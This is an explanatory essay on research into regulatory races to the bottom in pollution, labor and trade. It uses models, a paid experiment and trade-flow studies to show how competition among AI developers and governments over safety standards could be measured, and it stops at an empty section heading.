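# What research on environmental, corporate and labor races to the bottom teaches about measuring AI safety standards

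## What a race to the bottom is and what would show one

A race to the bottom is a process in which competitors lower a standard because their rivals have lowered theirs, or because they expect their rivals to. The competitors may be governments that want factories or companies that want customers. The standard may limit the smoke from a chimney, protect the right to strike, or require a safety test before a product goes on sale. Saleska and Engel (1998), in *Facts Are Stubborn Things*, call the idea a central rationale for giving pollution control to the U.S. federal government. The argument is that states setting their own rules would undercut one another to attract industry, and all of them would end up with dirtier air and no more factories than before. People now worry about the same thing in artificial intelligence, where a small number of companies compete to release the most capable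 systems and governments compete to have those companies succeed in their own countries.

### Three links

A textbook race to the bottom requires three conditions. Strict standards must be costly, business or some other advantage must move to whoever has the laxer standard, and the competitors who lose out must respond by lowering their own standards. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveys research on labor, the environment, corporate governance and finance. Carruthers and Lamoreaux combine the first two conditions, so they list only two: firms must migrate in response to differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence that migration. They conclude that both hold only in rare circumstances.

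Keeping the links separate matters because many well-known studies test only one of them. Research on pollution and trade is the best example. A pollution haven effect exists when stricter environmental rules reduce a place's output, exports or investment in polluting industries. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that freer trade moves polluting industry to places with weak rules. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis can be true only if the effect is strong, but the effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false, because rules are only one of many things that determine where goods are made. Duan, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the "Pollution Haven"*, built a model of world trade in which the effect exists but the hypothesis fails. When they gave every country the same pollution tax, polluting production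 shifted towards the countries that had been strict. When they instead cut trade costs by 20%, polluting industry did not concentrate in the lax countries, mainly because differences in productivity outweighed the differences in rules.

Neither costs nor the movement of industry is itself a race, because both can occur without any country changing its standards in response. A country could keep the same weak smoke limit for thirty years and attract many smelters, while the neighbors that lost those smelters never changed their own limits.

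In the opposite case, which matters more for AI, governments race even though no companies move. A governor who thinks that factories will leave may loosen a pollution limit, and the governor next door may do the same in response, even if no factory was going to leave. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, argue that if politicians believe foreign investment follows weak labor standards, the belief alone could produce a race. Saleska and Engel thought they saw something similar in the United States. In a survey by Engel, a substantial minority of state regulators reported that their states had relaxed environmental standards out of concern about losing industry. Yet studies of where companies build plants kept finding that such standards hardly mattered. One of them, by Timothy Bartik, estimated that a state moving from average to the strictest third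 on particulate pollution would lose at most 3.3% of its new plants. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* also found that state regulators were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. So even good evidence that companies stay put does not show whether governments are racing.

Scholars also dispute what "bottom" means. Under the law professor Richard Revesz's definition, which Saleska and Engel quote, competition must make a state laxer than an otherwise identical state with no competitors, and the laxer standard must leave society worse off. The legal scholar Peter Swire called the first part a race to laxity and the second a race to undesirability. Revesz argued that a state might have started out too strict, in which case competition would benefit it. Saleska and Engel replied that a state that relaxes its rules and gains no industry has given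 up clean air without getting anything in return. Most of the statistical work covers only laxity, since it is hard enough to measure whether standards fell without also determining what they should have been.

### Telling a race from its lookalikes

Two competitors' standards can fall over the same few years for several reasons, and a race is only one of them. A race can also happen without producing a falling trend in the data. The table gives invented scores for two competitors over three years, where 10 is the strictest.

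| Pattern | A in years 1, 2, 3 | B in years 1, 2, 3 | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | 8, 6, 6 | 8, 8, 6 | A cuts, and B cuts because A did |
| Common shock | 8, 8, 6 | 8, 8, 6 | A recession pushes both down, and neither is reacting to the other |
| Regulatory chill | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | Each would have risen to 7 but fears losing business |
| Stuck at a low level | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | Both fell years ago, or never had a higher standard |
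| California effect | 8, 8, 8 | 4, 6, 8 | B's exporters already meet A's rules and want the same rules at home |

A common shock is an event that moves several actors' standards together although none is reacting to another. In the table, the shock is recognizable because A and B cut in the same year. Timing is less reliable in real data. Two competitors in a race may cut at the same time because each expects the other to cut, and a recession that reaches B a year after A can make B seem to be reacting to A. Agreements can also move standards together. Holzinger and Knill (2004) argue that in Europe, cooperation through the European Union overlaps with competition in shaping national environmental policy. Carruthers and Lamoreaux find that where rules converge, the cause is more often deliberate harmonization or imitation than competition.

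Regulatory chill is competitive pressure that stops standards from rising, without making them fall. Neumayer (2001), in *Do countries fail to raise environmental standards?*, points out that it is hard to test because the claim is about something that did not happen, which leaves no event to count. He therefore relies on cases. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon dioxide and energy, but made it conditional on other rich countries introducing something similar. They did not, and eight years later there was still no tax. A chart of European carbon taxes over that period would show a flat line, with no sign of the failed proposal.

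Chill does sometimes leave a trace, though. Many American states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. These laws have dates and texts, so a researcher can study how they spread, and Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states drove their spread. (Usage varies here. Saleska and Engel count a failure to adopt a standard, or a delay in adopting one, as relaxing it, which puts some of what Neumayer calls chill under the heading of a race.)

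Being stuck at a low level is a separate case. The two competitors scoring 2 may have raced down to that level before anyone began keeping records, or they may never have wanted a higher one. A study of yearly changes will find little in either case, because the scores do not change. Such a study can therefore miss a race that has already finished, which is the kind people should worry about most.

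The California effect is the opposite of a race to the bottom, in that strict rules in a large market spread to producers and governments elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel, who popularized the term, explained the business reason in an interview with the public broadcaster WQLN (2022). About one in eight American consumer dollars is spent in California, so a company that does not want to make two versions of a product may as well make them all to California's rules. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, add a political reason. Exporters who have already paid to meet the strict standard have a reason to lobby for it at home, where it burdens local rivals who have not. In the 1980s, German carmakers' heavy sales in the United States strengthened their government's support for tighter exhaust limits across Europe. The effect is stronger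 for standards on the product itself than for standards on how foreign factories make it, because a government can turn away a dirty car at the border.

Finding that one government's standards follow another's is not enough to show a race to the bottom. Davies and Vadlamannati describe such following as necessary for a race but equally consistent with a race to the top, in which workers see better protections abroad and demand them at home. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the response is lopsided. A state in a race to the bottom should respond when its competitors are laxer than it is and ignore them when they are stricter. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in how American states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. The states clearly reacted to one another, but not in the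 lopsided way, which the political science site Good Authority took as casting doubt on fears of a race. More recently, Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules and did find the lopsided response. The two studies cover different programs and periods, so they do not flatly contradict each other, but the later one shows that the 2007 result did not settle the question.

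### Law, enforcement and practice

Stringency means how demanding a standard is, and it can be measured in the law, in enforcement, or in actual behavior. For air pollution, these are the legal limit on a factory's emissions, how often inspectors visit and issue fines, and how much the factory emits. Competitors can race to the bottom in any of these while the others stay the same. The less visible changes are tempting, since a government can cut inspections without a vote in parliament.

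Davies and Vadlamannati used labor data that score laws and practices separately for 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. The correlation between the two scores is only 0.20, on a scale where 1 would mean that they move in perfect step, so a country's laws are a poor guide to what its workers experience. The two economists found governments following each other mainly in practices. But the practices score counts recorded violations, and workers who feel secure enough to complain will generate more records, so a country's score can worsen because conditions there are improving.

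### Separating cause from coincidence

Saleska and Engel also compared states by how often their regulators reported relaxing rules for the sake of industry. The economies of the states that did so most grew no faster, and in a couple of sectors they grew more slowly. Saleska and Engel took this as a sign that relaxing rules brings no economic benefit. But slow growth may have come first and led worried regulators to relax the rules. Economists call this problem endogeneity, which means that the supposed cause is itself affected by the outcome, or that something unmeasured affects both. The way a study gets around this problem is called its identification strategy, and three such strategies are common in research on races.

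**Fixed effects** are controls that remove lasting differences between units, so that a study compares only changes over time. Suppose that coastal states have deep harbors, which attract refineries, and also have voters who like strict pollution rules. Comparing all the states in a single year would make it look as if strict rules attract refineries. Fixed effects compare each state with itself in other years, so the harbor, which never changes, doesn't affect the result. The method cannot remove the effects of things that change, such as a state growing richer. It also discards the information in the lasting differences, so it reveals little about competitors that are stuck at a low level.

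An **instrumental variable** is something that shifts the supposed cause but affects the outcome through no other route. If state A's standards depend on state B's and B's depend on A's, a correlation between them cannot show which state is following the other. Suppose B elects a new governor because of a local scandal, and the governor loosens pollution limits. If A then loosens its own, the scandal is a plausible instrument, because it could have affected A's limits only through B's. The instrument fails if voters in both states were already turning against regulation. Davies and Vadlamannati used other countries' characteristics, such as income, reasoning that these shape those countries' standards without depending on the home country's standards. How far to trust a result of this kind usually depends on whether such an assumption is believable.

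Suppose a researcher uses a **before-and-after comparison with a control group** to study a state that halves its factory inspections. New plants there rise from 10 to 14 a year, while in similar states that changed nothing they rise from 10 to 13. The estimated effect is (14 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 1 plant a year, not 4. This estimate is valid only if the state would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others, and if its change didn't affect them. In a race to the bottom, the second condition is doubtful because the control states are competitors that are expected to react.

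### Who might race in AI

Both AI developers and governments could race to the bottom on safety standards. The developers of the most advanced models set many of their own standards, and governments decide how much of this to require by law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most risk management in the field is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

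A developer sets out its standards in a safety framework, a published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The core is a set of if-then promises. For example, OpenAI promises in its framework that if a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, it will not release the model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the evaluation organization METR, compared the frameworks of twelve developers. All twelve described safeguards for release and some form of accountability. Nine defined dangerous levels of capability, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

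These frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Zhu (2026) explains in *Silent Revision* that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must maintain one, and that California requires large developers to publish one and justify any material change within thirty days. California's statute also requires developers to follow their frameworks, but leaves them considerable freedom over how demanding to make them. Neumayer saw a danger in a similar arrangement between countries, because a government that knows it will have to enforce a higher standard has one more reason not to adopt it.

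All three links have a counterpart among AI developers. Tests and safeguards take time and staff. Users, investment and the prestige of releasing first can move to a rival, as factories can move to another jurisdiction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for a response by allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Few governments have stated so plainly in writing that they are ready to follow a competitor, though the European Commission's conditional carbon tax comes close. Such a clause shows that a response is possible, but not that one has taken place. In Zhu's count, three quarters of the traced changes to earlier commitments weakened or removed them, but this falling trend doesn't establish that developers were responding to rivals either. The distinction between law, enforcement and practice also matters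 here, because a company could shorten its testing without changing its framework, or loosen the framework to match what it was already doing.

So far, the evidence of a race between governments consists mostly of statements, though there are many. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight, and Google complaining that policymakers have ignored the harm misguided regulation does to national competitiveness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Companies have an obvious interest in making such warnings, and Neumayer asked whether politicians took German industry's threats to leave seriously or dismissed them as empty. With AI, officials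 are repeating the argument themselves. That is some evidence that they believe regulation could lose them ground to competitors, as a race requires, even if no developer ever moves abroad. A government may also fear a rival country's lead in the technology more than the loss of a company, and a test that only tracks where companies locate would miss that motive.

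## What formal models and laboratory games predict

Competition between governments or companies leads to a race to the bottom in some economic models but not in others. In some models governments adopt the standards their citizens want, and in at least one, standards become too strict. The outcome depends mostly on who is harmed by a weak standard and on how much a competitor gains by undercutting the others or moving first.

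### When competing governments choose well

The best-known result in favor of competition comes from *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988). In their model, local governments want to attract capital, such as factories and machinery, because it raises wages. Each government sets a tax or subsidy on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. If the residents are identical workers who decide by majority vote, the government doesn't tax capital, and it tightens the environmental standard until going further would lower wages by more than residents think the cleaner air is worth. A planner acting for the whole country would make the same choices.

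The result holds because the people who would earn the extra wages also breathe the air. Suppose, with invented figures, that a looser pollution limit would make a town's factories more productive and raise wages by $8 million a year, while residents value the clean air they would lose at $10 million. They keep the limit. Now suppose the town taxes capital to pay for its schools, and a looser limit would attract enough new factories to bring in $3 million in tax. The town would then gain $11 million for a $10 million loss, so it loosens the limit. But the country gains nothing from the $3 million, because the new factories would have paid their taxes somewhere else. Other towns have the same reason to loosen their own limits.

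Oates and Schwab found that a tax on capital distorts environmental choices as well as budgets. They found that differences among residents also distort environmental choices. For example, a majority made up of workers could vote for higher wages and dirtier air against the wishes of retired residents.

The favorable result also requires the harm to stay local, which makes it a poor guide to AI. An AI system released in one country can hurt people in others, who have no vote on its rules. *International Trade, Minimum Quality Standards and the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Petropoulou, 2008) models such spillovers with two governments whose minimum quality standards affect each other's countries. The governments end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by acting in its own interest, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated.

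### Open economies and new competitors

*Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren, 2023) models how working conditions change as countries open up to trade. In the model, making a product takes many tasks, and employers place each task in the country that can do it most cheaply. Better conditions, such as longer breaks or more safety precautions, reduce output, so a country that requires them accepts lower wages. The model leaves out improvements that also make workers more productive, since these involve no trade-off. Each government chooses the standard that is best for its own citizens, taking other countries' standards as given.

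Every country in this model has stricter standards when it is open to trade than it would if closed. Trade raises incomes, and people with higher incomes want better working conditions. Governments also have a reason to set stricter standards than employers would choose themselves, because foreign buyers of the finished product pay part of the cost. Im and McLaren conclude that governments set stricter standards than is efficient, the opposite of what people who fear a race to the bottom expect.

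When more countries join an economy that is already open, the effect on standards depends on the newcomers' skills. If they are good at different tasks, incomes and standards keep rising. But newcomers with the same skills compete for the same work, so wages fall and a government that tightens its rules loses more work to its competitors. Standards therefore fall with each new rival. With a very large number of similar competitors, standards return to the level of a closed economy, but never fall below it.

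Im and McLaren give Mexico as an example of a country that experienced both effects at almost the same time. The North American Free Trade Agreement tied it more closely to American supply chains in the 1990s, which should have raised its labor standards. China's entry into the World Trade Organization added a competitor for the same kind of work, which should have lowered them. Two researchers who each studied only one of these events could reach opposite conclusions and both be right, because they would be making different comparisons.

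Since standards in this model start out inefficiently strict, new competition can lower them without doing harm, as Revesz argued could happen among American states. That conclusion depends on assuming that unregulated employers would provide efficient working conditions because they have to match what other employers offer workers. This is a strong assumption for the garment industry, and Im and McLaren themselves mention the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh, which killed 1,136 workers. Good international data on working conditions don't exist, so Im and McLaren tested related ideas on collective-bargaining rights instead. In a draft of that work, Im and McLaren (2021) found only small effects.

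*The Race to the Bottom, From the Bottom* (Chau and Kanbur, 2000) models poorer countries competing with each other to export to rich ones, whereas much of the debate over labor standards is about rich countries losing work to poor ones. In the model, a race to the bottom among the exporters is possible but not inevitable. A large exporter has some reason to keep its standards high, because its costs affect the world price and foreign buyers therefore pay part of them. A small exporter has little influence on the price. The outcome thus depends on the relative size of the large exporters, the share of the market held by small ones, and how demand in rich countries responds to price.

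Im and McLaren explain that when one exporter in Chau and Kanbur's model loosens its standards, the others may do best by loosening or tightening theirs, depending on the shape of the demand curve. Researchers who estimate how real countries react to each other therefore can't assume that competitors' standards will move together. Chau and Kanbur also found that trade protection in rich countries undermines standards in the poorer countries that export to them.

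### AI developers as racers

Governments in the models above want to attract or keep business, whereas companies in models of AI development usually cut corners because they want to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early example. According to Gan's summary of it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the value of being first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

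The incentive to race therefore depends largely on how much a company gains by being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this gain may be small, because a company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. They also argue that companies cooperate more easily when they trust each other, when a company loses little by being cautious alone, and when all of them would gain a lot from shared caution or suffer badly from shared recklessness.

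Gan models a race between three leading labs. Each lab gains commercially from finishing sooner but counts only its own share of the extra risk of catastrophe. The racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule designed to maximize their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab slows down, the benefit is much smaller because its rivals slow down only partly. Adding labs makes each one more willing to trade safety for speed, much as adding similar countries weakens labor standards in Im and McLaren's model.

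These numbers illustrate an argument and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose how strongly the labs respond to competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model can therefore help compare policies if labs are racing, but it isn't evidence that they are. For example, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race in Gan's model because it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

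Greater danger does not necessarily make a race worse. Gan describes a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

### How one number turns a race into caution

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies that have each developed an AI product that may be unsafe. Each company can release its product in the first period, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, as in the example below, which uses invented numbers.

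Suppose the two products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with an even chance of each. A safe product earns 100 per period, which the companies split if both are selling. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe in the period it is released. The catastrophe costs a company 120 if it is alone on the market, or each company 60 if both have released. After a catastrophe, the companies withdraw the product. A company that tests for one period learns for certain whether its product is safe.

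If one company releases now and the other waits, the early company expects to lose 10 in the first period, because it has an even chance of earning 100 or losing 120. But if the product turns out to be safe, the early company keeps most of the market in the second period. A 90% share is worth 45 on average, which brings its expected total to 35. The company that waited gets the other 10% of the market if the product is safe, which is worth 5 on average. The table repeats the calculation for smaller advantages.

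| Early company's share of the later market | Both release now | One releases, the other waits | Both wait | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 each | 35 and 5 | 25 each | Both release |
| 65% | 20 each | 22.5 and 17.5 | 25 each | Both release or both wait |
| 55% | 20 each | 17.5 and 22.5 | 25 each | Both wait |

When the company that releases first keeps 90% of the market, releasing now is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore release, and each has an expected payoff of 20, compared with 25 if both had waited. When the first company keeps only 55%, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. The two cases differ only in the reward for being first, since the product is equally dangerous and the tests are equally good in both.

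At 65%, a company should release if it expects its rival to release, and wait if it expects its rival to wait. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. A rumor that a competitor is about to launch could start it.

The race in the 90% case would be hard to measure because each company would release early even if its rival became more cautious. A study that looked for reactions to the rival's decisions would find none, even though competition causes the early releases. A single company with the same product and no rival would expect 40 from releasing now and 50 from waiting, so it would wait.

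Choi and colleagues also find that a race becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so a company can expect to face its rival in the later market, where a head start is valuable.

Similar technology can also have the opposite effect, leading both companies to wait when they would earn more by releasing early. Suppose the chance that both products are unsafe is 62%, a catastrophe costs 100, and the early company keeps 55% of the later market. Testing now misses three in ten unsafe products. If both companies release early, each expects to earn 7. If only one does, it expects to lose about 3, while the other learns from that release whether the product is safe and expects to earn about 17. So both wait, and each expects to earn about 3, less than half of what it would expect if both released early.

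This waiting is excessive only from the companies' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that society is better off when neither company releases early, provided that a catastrophe would do enough harm to everyone else and the two periods matter about equally. Slow releases are therefore not evidence that companies have good safety standards, because each company may be waiting to learn from another's release.

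In the model, companies decide when to release a product but not how much to spend on making it safe, which is an important omission. They can also withdraw a dangerous product after one period, which a developer can't do once it has published an AI model for anyone to download.

### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race of this kind using pairs of participants recruited online, who each played a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

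The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. A single round paid at most 2.4 units, so the prize mattered most. A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The more often the winner had played Unsafe, the greater the risk, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

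The payoffs may help to explain why the extra risk made no difference. If players can only be always Safe or always Unsafe, two Safe players expect 59 units each. A player who switches to Unsafe against a Safe opponent expects 109 units when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 49 when it is 60% and 12 when it is 90%. Mutual safety can therefore last at the two higher risk levels but not at 10%. Mutual unsafety can also last at the higher levels, because a player who stays Safe against an Unsafe opponent expects only 5 units, while playing Unsafe as well brings 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% thus changes which outcomes can last, but raising it to 90% does not change them further. This account is incomplete, because when Fernández Domingos and Han added players who copy their opponent's last move, the theory did predict more caution at 90%.

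People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, about 64% of the time, but the difference was only just statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han added this version later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. The participants also differed, with about 69% being South African in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The result is therefore weak evidence that a lower risk made people more reckless.

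An exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers had not predicted, found that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The estimated coefficient was about 0.61 in a logistic regression, a standard method for analyzing yes-or-no choices. For someone who had played Safe in the previous round of a roughly even race, this means the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

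Some of this pattern may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than the kind of response a race requires. If both players in a pair tend to be reckless, each one's Unsafe moves will often follow the other's even if neither is reacting. In a separate analysis that allowed each pair its own underlying tendency to play Unsafe, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The two analyses also differ in other ways, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much of the first estimate was a real reaction.

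The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Since playing Unsafe is also how people get ahead, it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from that player's habits.

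Experiments with paid participants can show that a pattern of behavior is possible, but under simpler conditions than in any real industry, since the researchers know every payoff and see every move. In this game, many people took large risks to win, and their appetite for risk in other gambles didn't predict who would. If companies also loosen their safety standards when a rival does, it need not be because their executives love risk.

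The experiment can't show how often companies do this, or how large the effect would be. Someone playing for a few pounds over twenty minutes has no investors, safety staff, regulators or reputation to think about. Participants saw their opponent's move after every round, while an AI developer can read a rival's published safety framework without knowing how carefully the rival follows it. The rules also meant that only winners could suffer a setback. In a real AI catastrophe, the company that came second could be hurt as badly as the winner, and so could people who were never in the race.

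The experiment also cannot show that competition itself makes people reckless, because every participant had an opponent. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology alone, with the same rewards and risks.

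## Tests using trade flows and pollution control costs

Researchers can use trade records to test the first two links of a race outside a model or a laboratory. If strict pollution rules are costly and business moves to avoid them, a country that tightens its rules should import more of the goods that become expensive to make at home, and export fewer of them. Most of the early tests used American data because the U.S. Census Bureau surveyed manufacturers about their spending on pollution control from the mid-1970s until 1994, and no other country had comparable figures over such a long period.

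Economists call this spending abatement cost and usually divide it by an industry's value added, which is the value of its output minus what it pays other companies for materials. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) put the average for American industries between 1977 and 1986 at 1.22% of value added. Magazine publishers spent 0.025%, while producers of metals such as copper and aluminum spent 11.8%. With a range that wide, any effect on trade seemed like it should be easy to see.

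### Early comparisons between industries

Joseph Kalt (1988) compared 78 American industries to see whether those whose compliance costs rose most between 1967 and 1977 also lost exports relative to imports. Across all 78 he found no statistically significant relationship. Among manufacturers alone he found the expected loss, but it became larger and more certain when he left out the chemical industry. This was troubling because chemical companies had some of the highest abatement costs in the country and still exported successfully.

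Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger (1993) studied trade with Mexico when the United States was debating the North American Free Trade Agreement. They used 1987 data on total imports from Mexico, imports that Mexican plants had assembled for American companies, and activity in the export factories along the border. An industry's labor use explained much of the variation among industries, but its pollution abatement costs explained almost none. In some of their calculations, industries with higher abatement costs had significantly lower imports. James Tobey (1990) compared 23 countries rather than industries within one country, and found that the strictness of a country's environmental rules had no detectable effect on its trade in five heavily polluting industries.

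One explanation is that abatement costs are too small to matter. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* describes them as usually a small fraction of a company's total costs. Another is the Porter hypothesis, business scholar Michael Porter's idea that regulation pushes companies into innovations that end up saving them money. Levinson and Taylor doubted both explanations. They argued that a small cost should have a small effect, and that it is hard to see why it would have none, or one in the wrong direction. They suspected that the results came from a flaw in the method of comparison.

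### Comparing each industry with itself

To show what was going wrong, Levinson and Taylor first repeated the simple comparison with their own data on 132 industries. The 20 cleanest industries, meaning those with the lowest abatement costs, spent 0.12% of value added on abatement, and the 20 dirtiest spent 4.8%. Net imports (imports minus exports) from Mexico were slightly higher in the clean group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Net imports from Canada were clearly higher in the dirty group. At face value, this meant Americans were buying dirty goods from a rich country with presumably strict rules and clean goods from a poorer country with presumably lax ones.

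This pattern probably reflects natural resources and labor costs much more than regulation. Canada has abundant natural resources, and processing them causes heavy pollution. American net imports of Canadian wood pulp, for example, were worth 45% of American pulp mills' shipments. Mexico's advantage was inexpensive labor, which suits cleaner industries such as assembly. A comparison between industries does not separate these advantages from the effect of pollution rules.

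Levinson and Taylor therefore estimated an equation that follows each industry over time:

*net imports = a × abatement cost + b × tariff + industry effect + year effect + error*

Net imports are a share of the value of the industry's American shipments, and abatement cost is a share of its value added. The industry fixed effect controls for lasting advantages such as Canada's forests, and the year effect controls for anything that changes imports in all industries at once, such as a strong dollar. The error term contains everything else, including Canadian and Mexican pollution rules, which Levinson and Taylor couldn't observe. They wanted to estimate *a*, the change in net imports that goes with a change in abatement cost.

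The estimate of *a* was 0.064 for Mexico and 0.53 for Canada. If an industry's abatement costs rose from 1% to 2% of value added, its net imports from Canada would rise by about half a percent of its shipments. A 1 percent rise in abatement costs (from 1% of value added to 1.01%, say) went with net imports 0.2 percent higher from Mexico and 0.4 percent higher from Canada. Levinson and Taylor calculated these percentages relative to an industry's total imports or exports, because net imports can be close to zero or negative, which makes a percentage change in them meaningless.

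The effect was now in the expected direction for both countries, but small. The average industry shipped $15.6 billion of goods a year, and its abatement costs rose by 0.64 percentage points of value added over the period. Multiplying these two figures together and then by 0.064 gives about $6.4 million in extra net imports from Mexico, while two-way trade with Mexico in the same industry grew by $154 million. Levinson and Taylor conceded that an effect of this size might not matter economically. For Canada, the estimated extra net imports were $53 million, while two-way trade grew by $601 million.

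### When the dirtiest industry leaves

A second problem, which fixed effects do not correct, is that published abatement costs are averages over broad categories that include both cleaner and dirtier industries. If strict rules drive the dirtiest industries abroad, their costs drop out of the average.

Suppose a category consists of three industries of equal size, which spend 2%, 4% and 12% of value added on abatement. The government then tightens its rules, and each industry's abatement costs rise by half.

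| | Cleanest | Middle | Dirtiest | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rules tighten | 2% | 4% | 12% | 6% |
| After, if all three stay | 3% | 6% | 18% | 9% |
| After, if the dirtiest leaves | 3% | 6% | gone | 4.5% |

The rules have become much stricter, but the measured average has fallen from 6% to 4.5%. Imports have risen, because the country now buys the dirtiest product from abroad. An economist who has only the averages and the trade figures would see lower abatement costs alongside higher imports and conclude that the country had relaxed its rules, or that abatement costs help domestic producers. The stronger the haven effect, the more misleading the data become. (Average safety spending by AI developers could mislead in the same way if the developers with the highest costs dropped out.)

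A change in another country's rules can distort the average too. Suppose the foreign country later tightens its rules and the dirtiest industry comes back. The home country's average doubles from 4.5% to 9% and its imports fall, although its own rules haven't changed. This also looks like evidence that higher abatement costs reduce imports.

The problem also affects comparisons between industries in a single year. Two categories could have the same rules and the same three kinds of industry, except that foreigners can make the second category's dirtiest product cheaply for some unrelated reason. If that industry leaves, the second category has an average cost of 3% and plenty of imports, while the first has an average of 6% and no imports. Kalt's comparison of changes removes lasting differences like this one, but it would still give misleading results if industries left during the ten years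 he studied.

Levinson and Taylor looked for signs of this in the national figures. They recalculated abatement costs for all of American manufacturing from 1974 to 1994 as if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1974. The recalculated costs were higher than the published ones, and higher still with narrower industry categories. American manufacturing had therefore shifted towards cleaner industries, and the published average understated how much stricter the rules had become. The calculation doesn't show why the shift happened, and changes in what people buy could have caused some of it. Even narrower categories would not solve the problem, since any practical category still contains cleaner and dirtier producers.

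The error can also go the other way. If the cleanest of the three industries leaves instead, the remaining two spend 6% and 18%, and the average rises to 12%, which exaggerates the change in the rules. Levinson and Taylor mention that this could happen because some very dirty industries depend on local natural resources, while cleaner assembly work moves easily. So their claim that earlier studies underestimated the haven effect is plausible, but it depends on which industries left.

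Abatement cost has other weaknesses as a measure of stringency. The survey required companies to estimate how much more they were spending than they would have without regulation. This is fairly easy for a filter on a chimney and much harder for a new furnace that is both cleaner and more efficient. A company that closes a plant to avoid installing expensive equipment reports no cost. Levinson and Taylor used only the cost of running pollution controls and ignored investment in new equipment, because reported investment fell from about 0.8% of value added in 1975 to 0.2% in 1984, while the cost of running the controls was growing quickly. Investment may have fallen partly because many rules exempt existing plants, which leads companies to keep old plants running and invest less in new ones, especially in the industries with the strictest rules.

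Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, argue that such problems are conceptual and that more data won't remove them. They list four obstacles: regulation has many dimensions that no single number captures, trade and measured stringency affect each other, the mix of industries changes, and rules treat old and new equipment differently. *Measuring environmental regulatory stringency* proposes using emissions data instead of cost data.

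### Using geography to isolate the effect of rules

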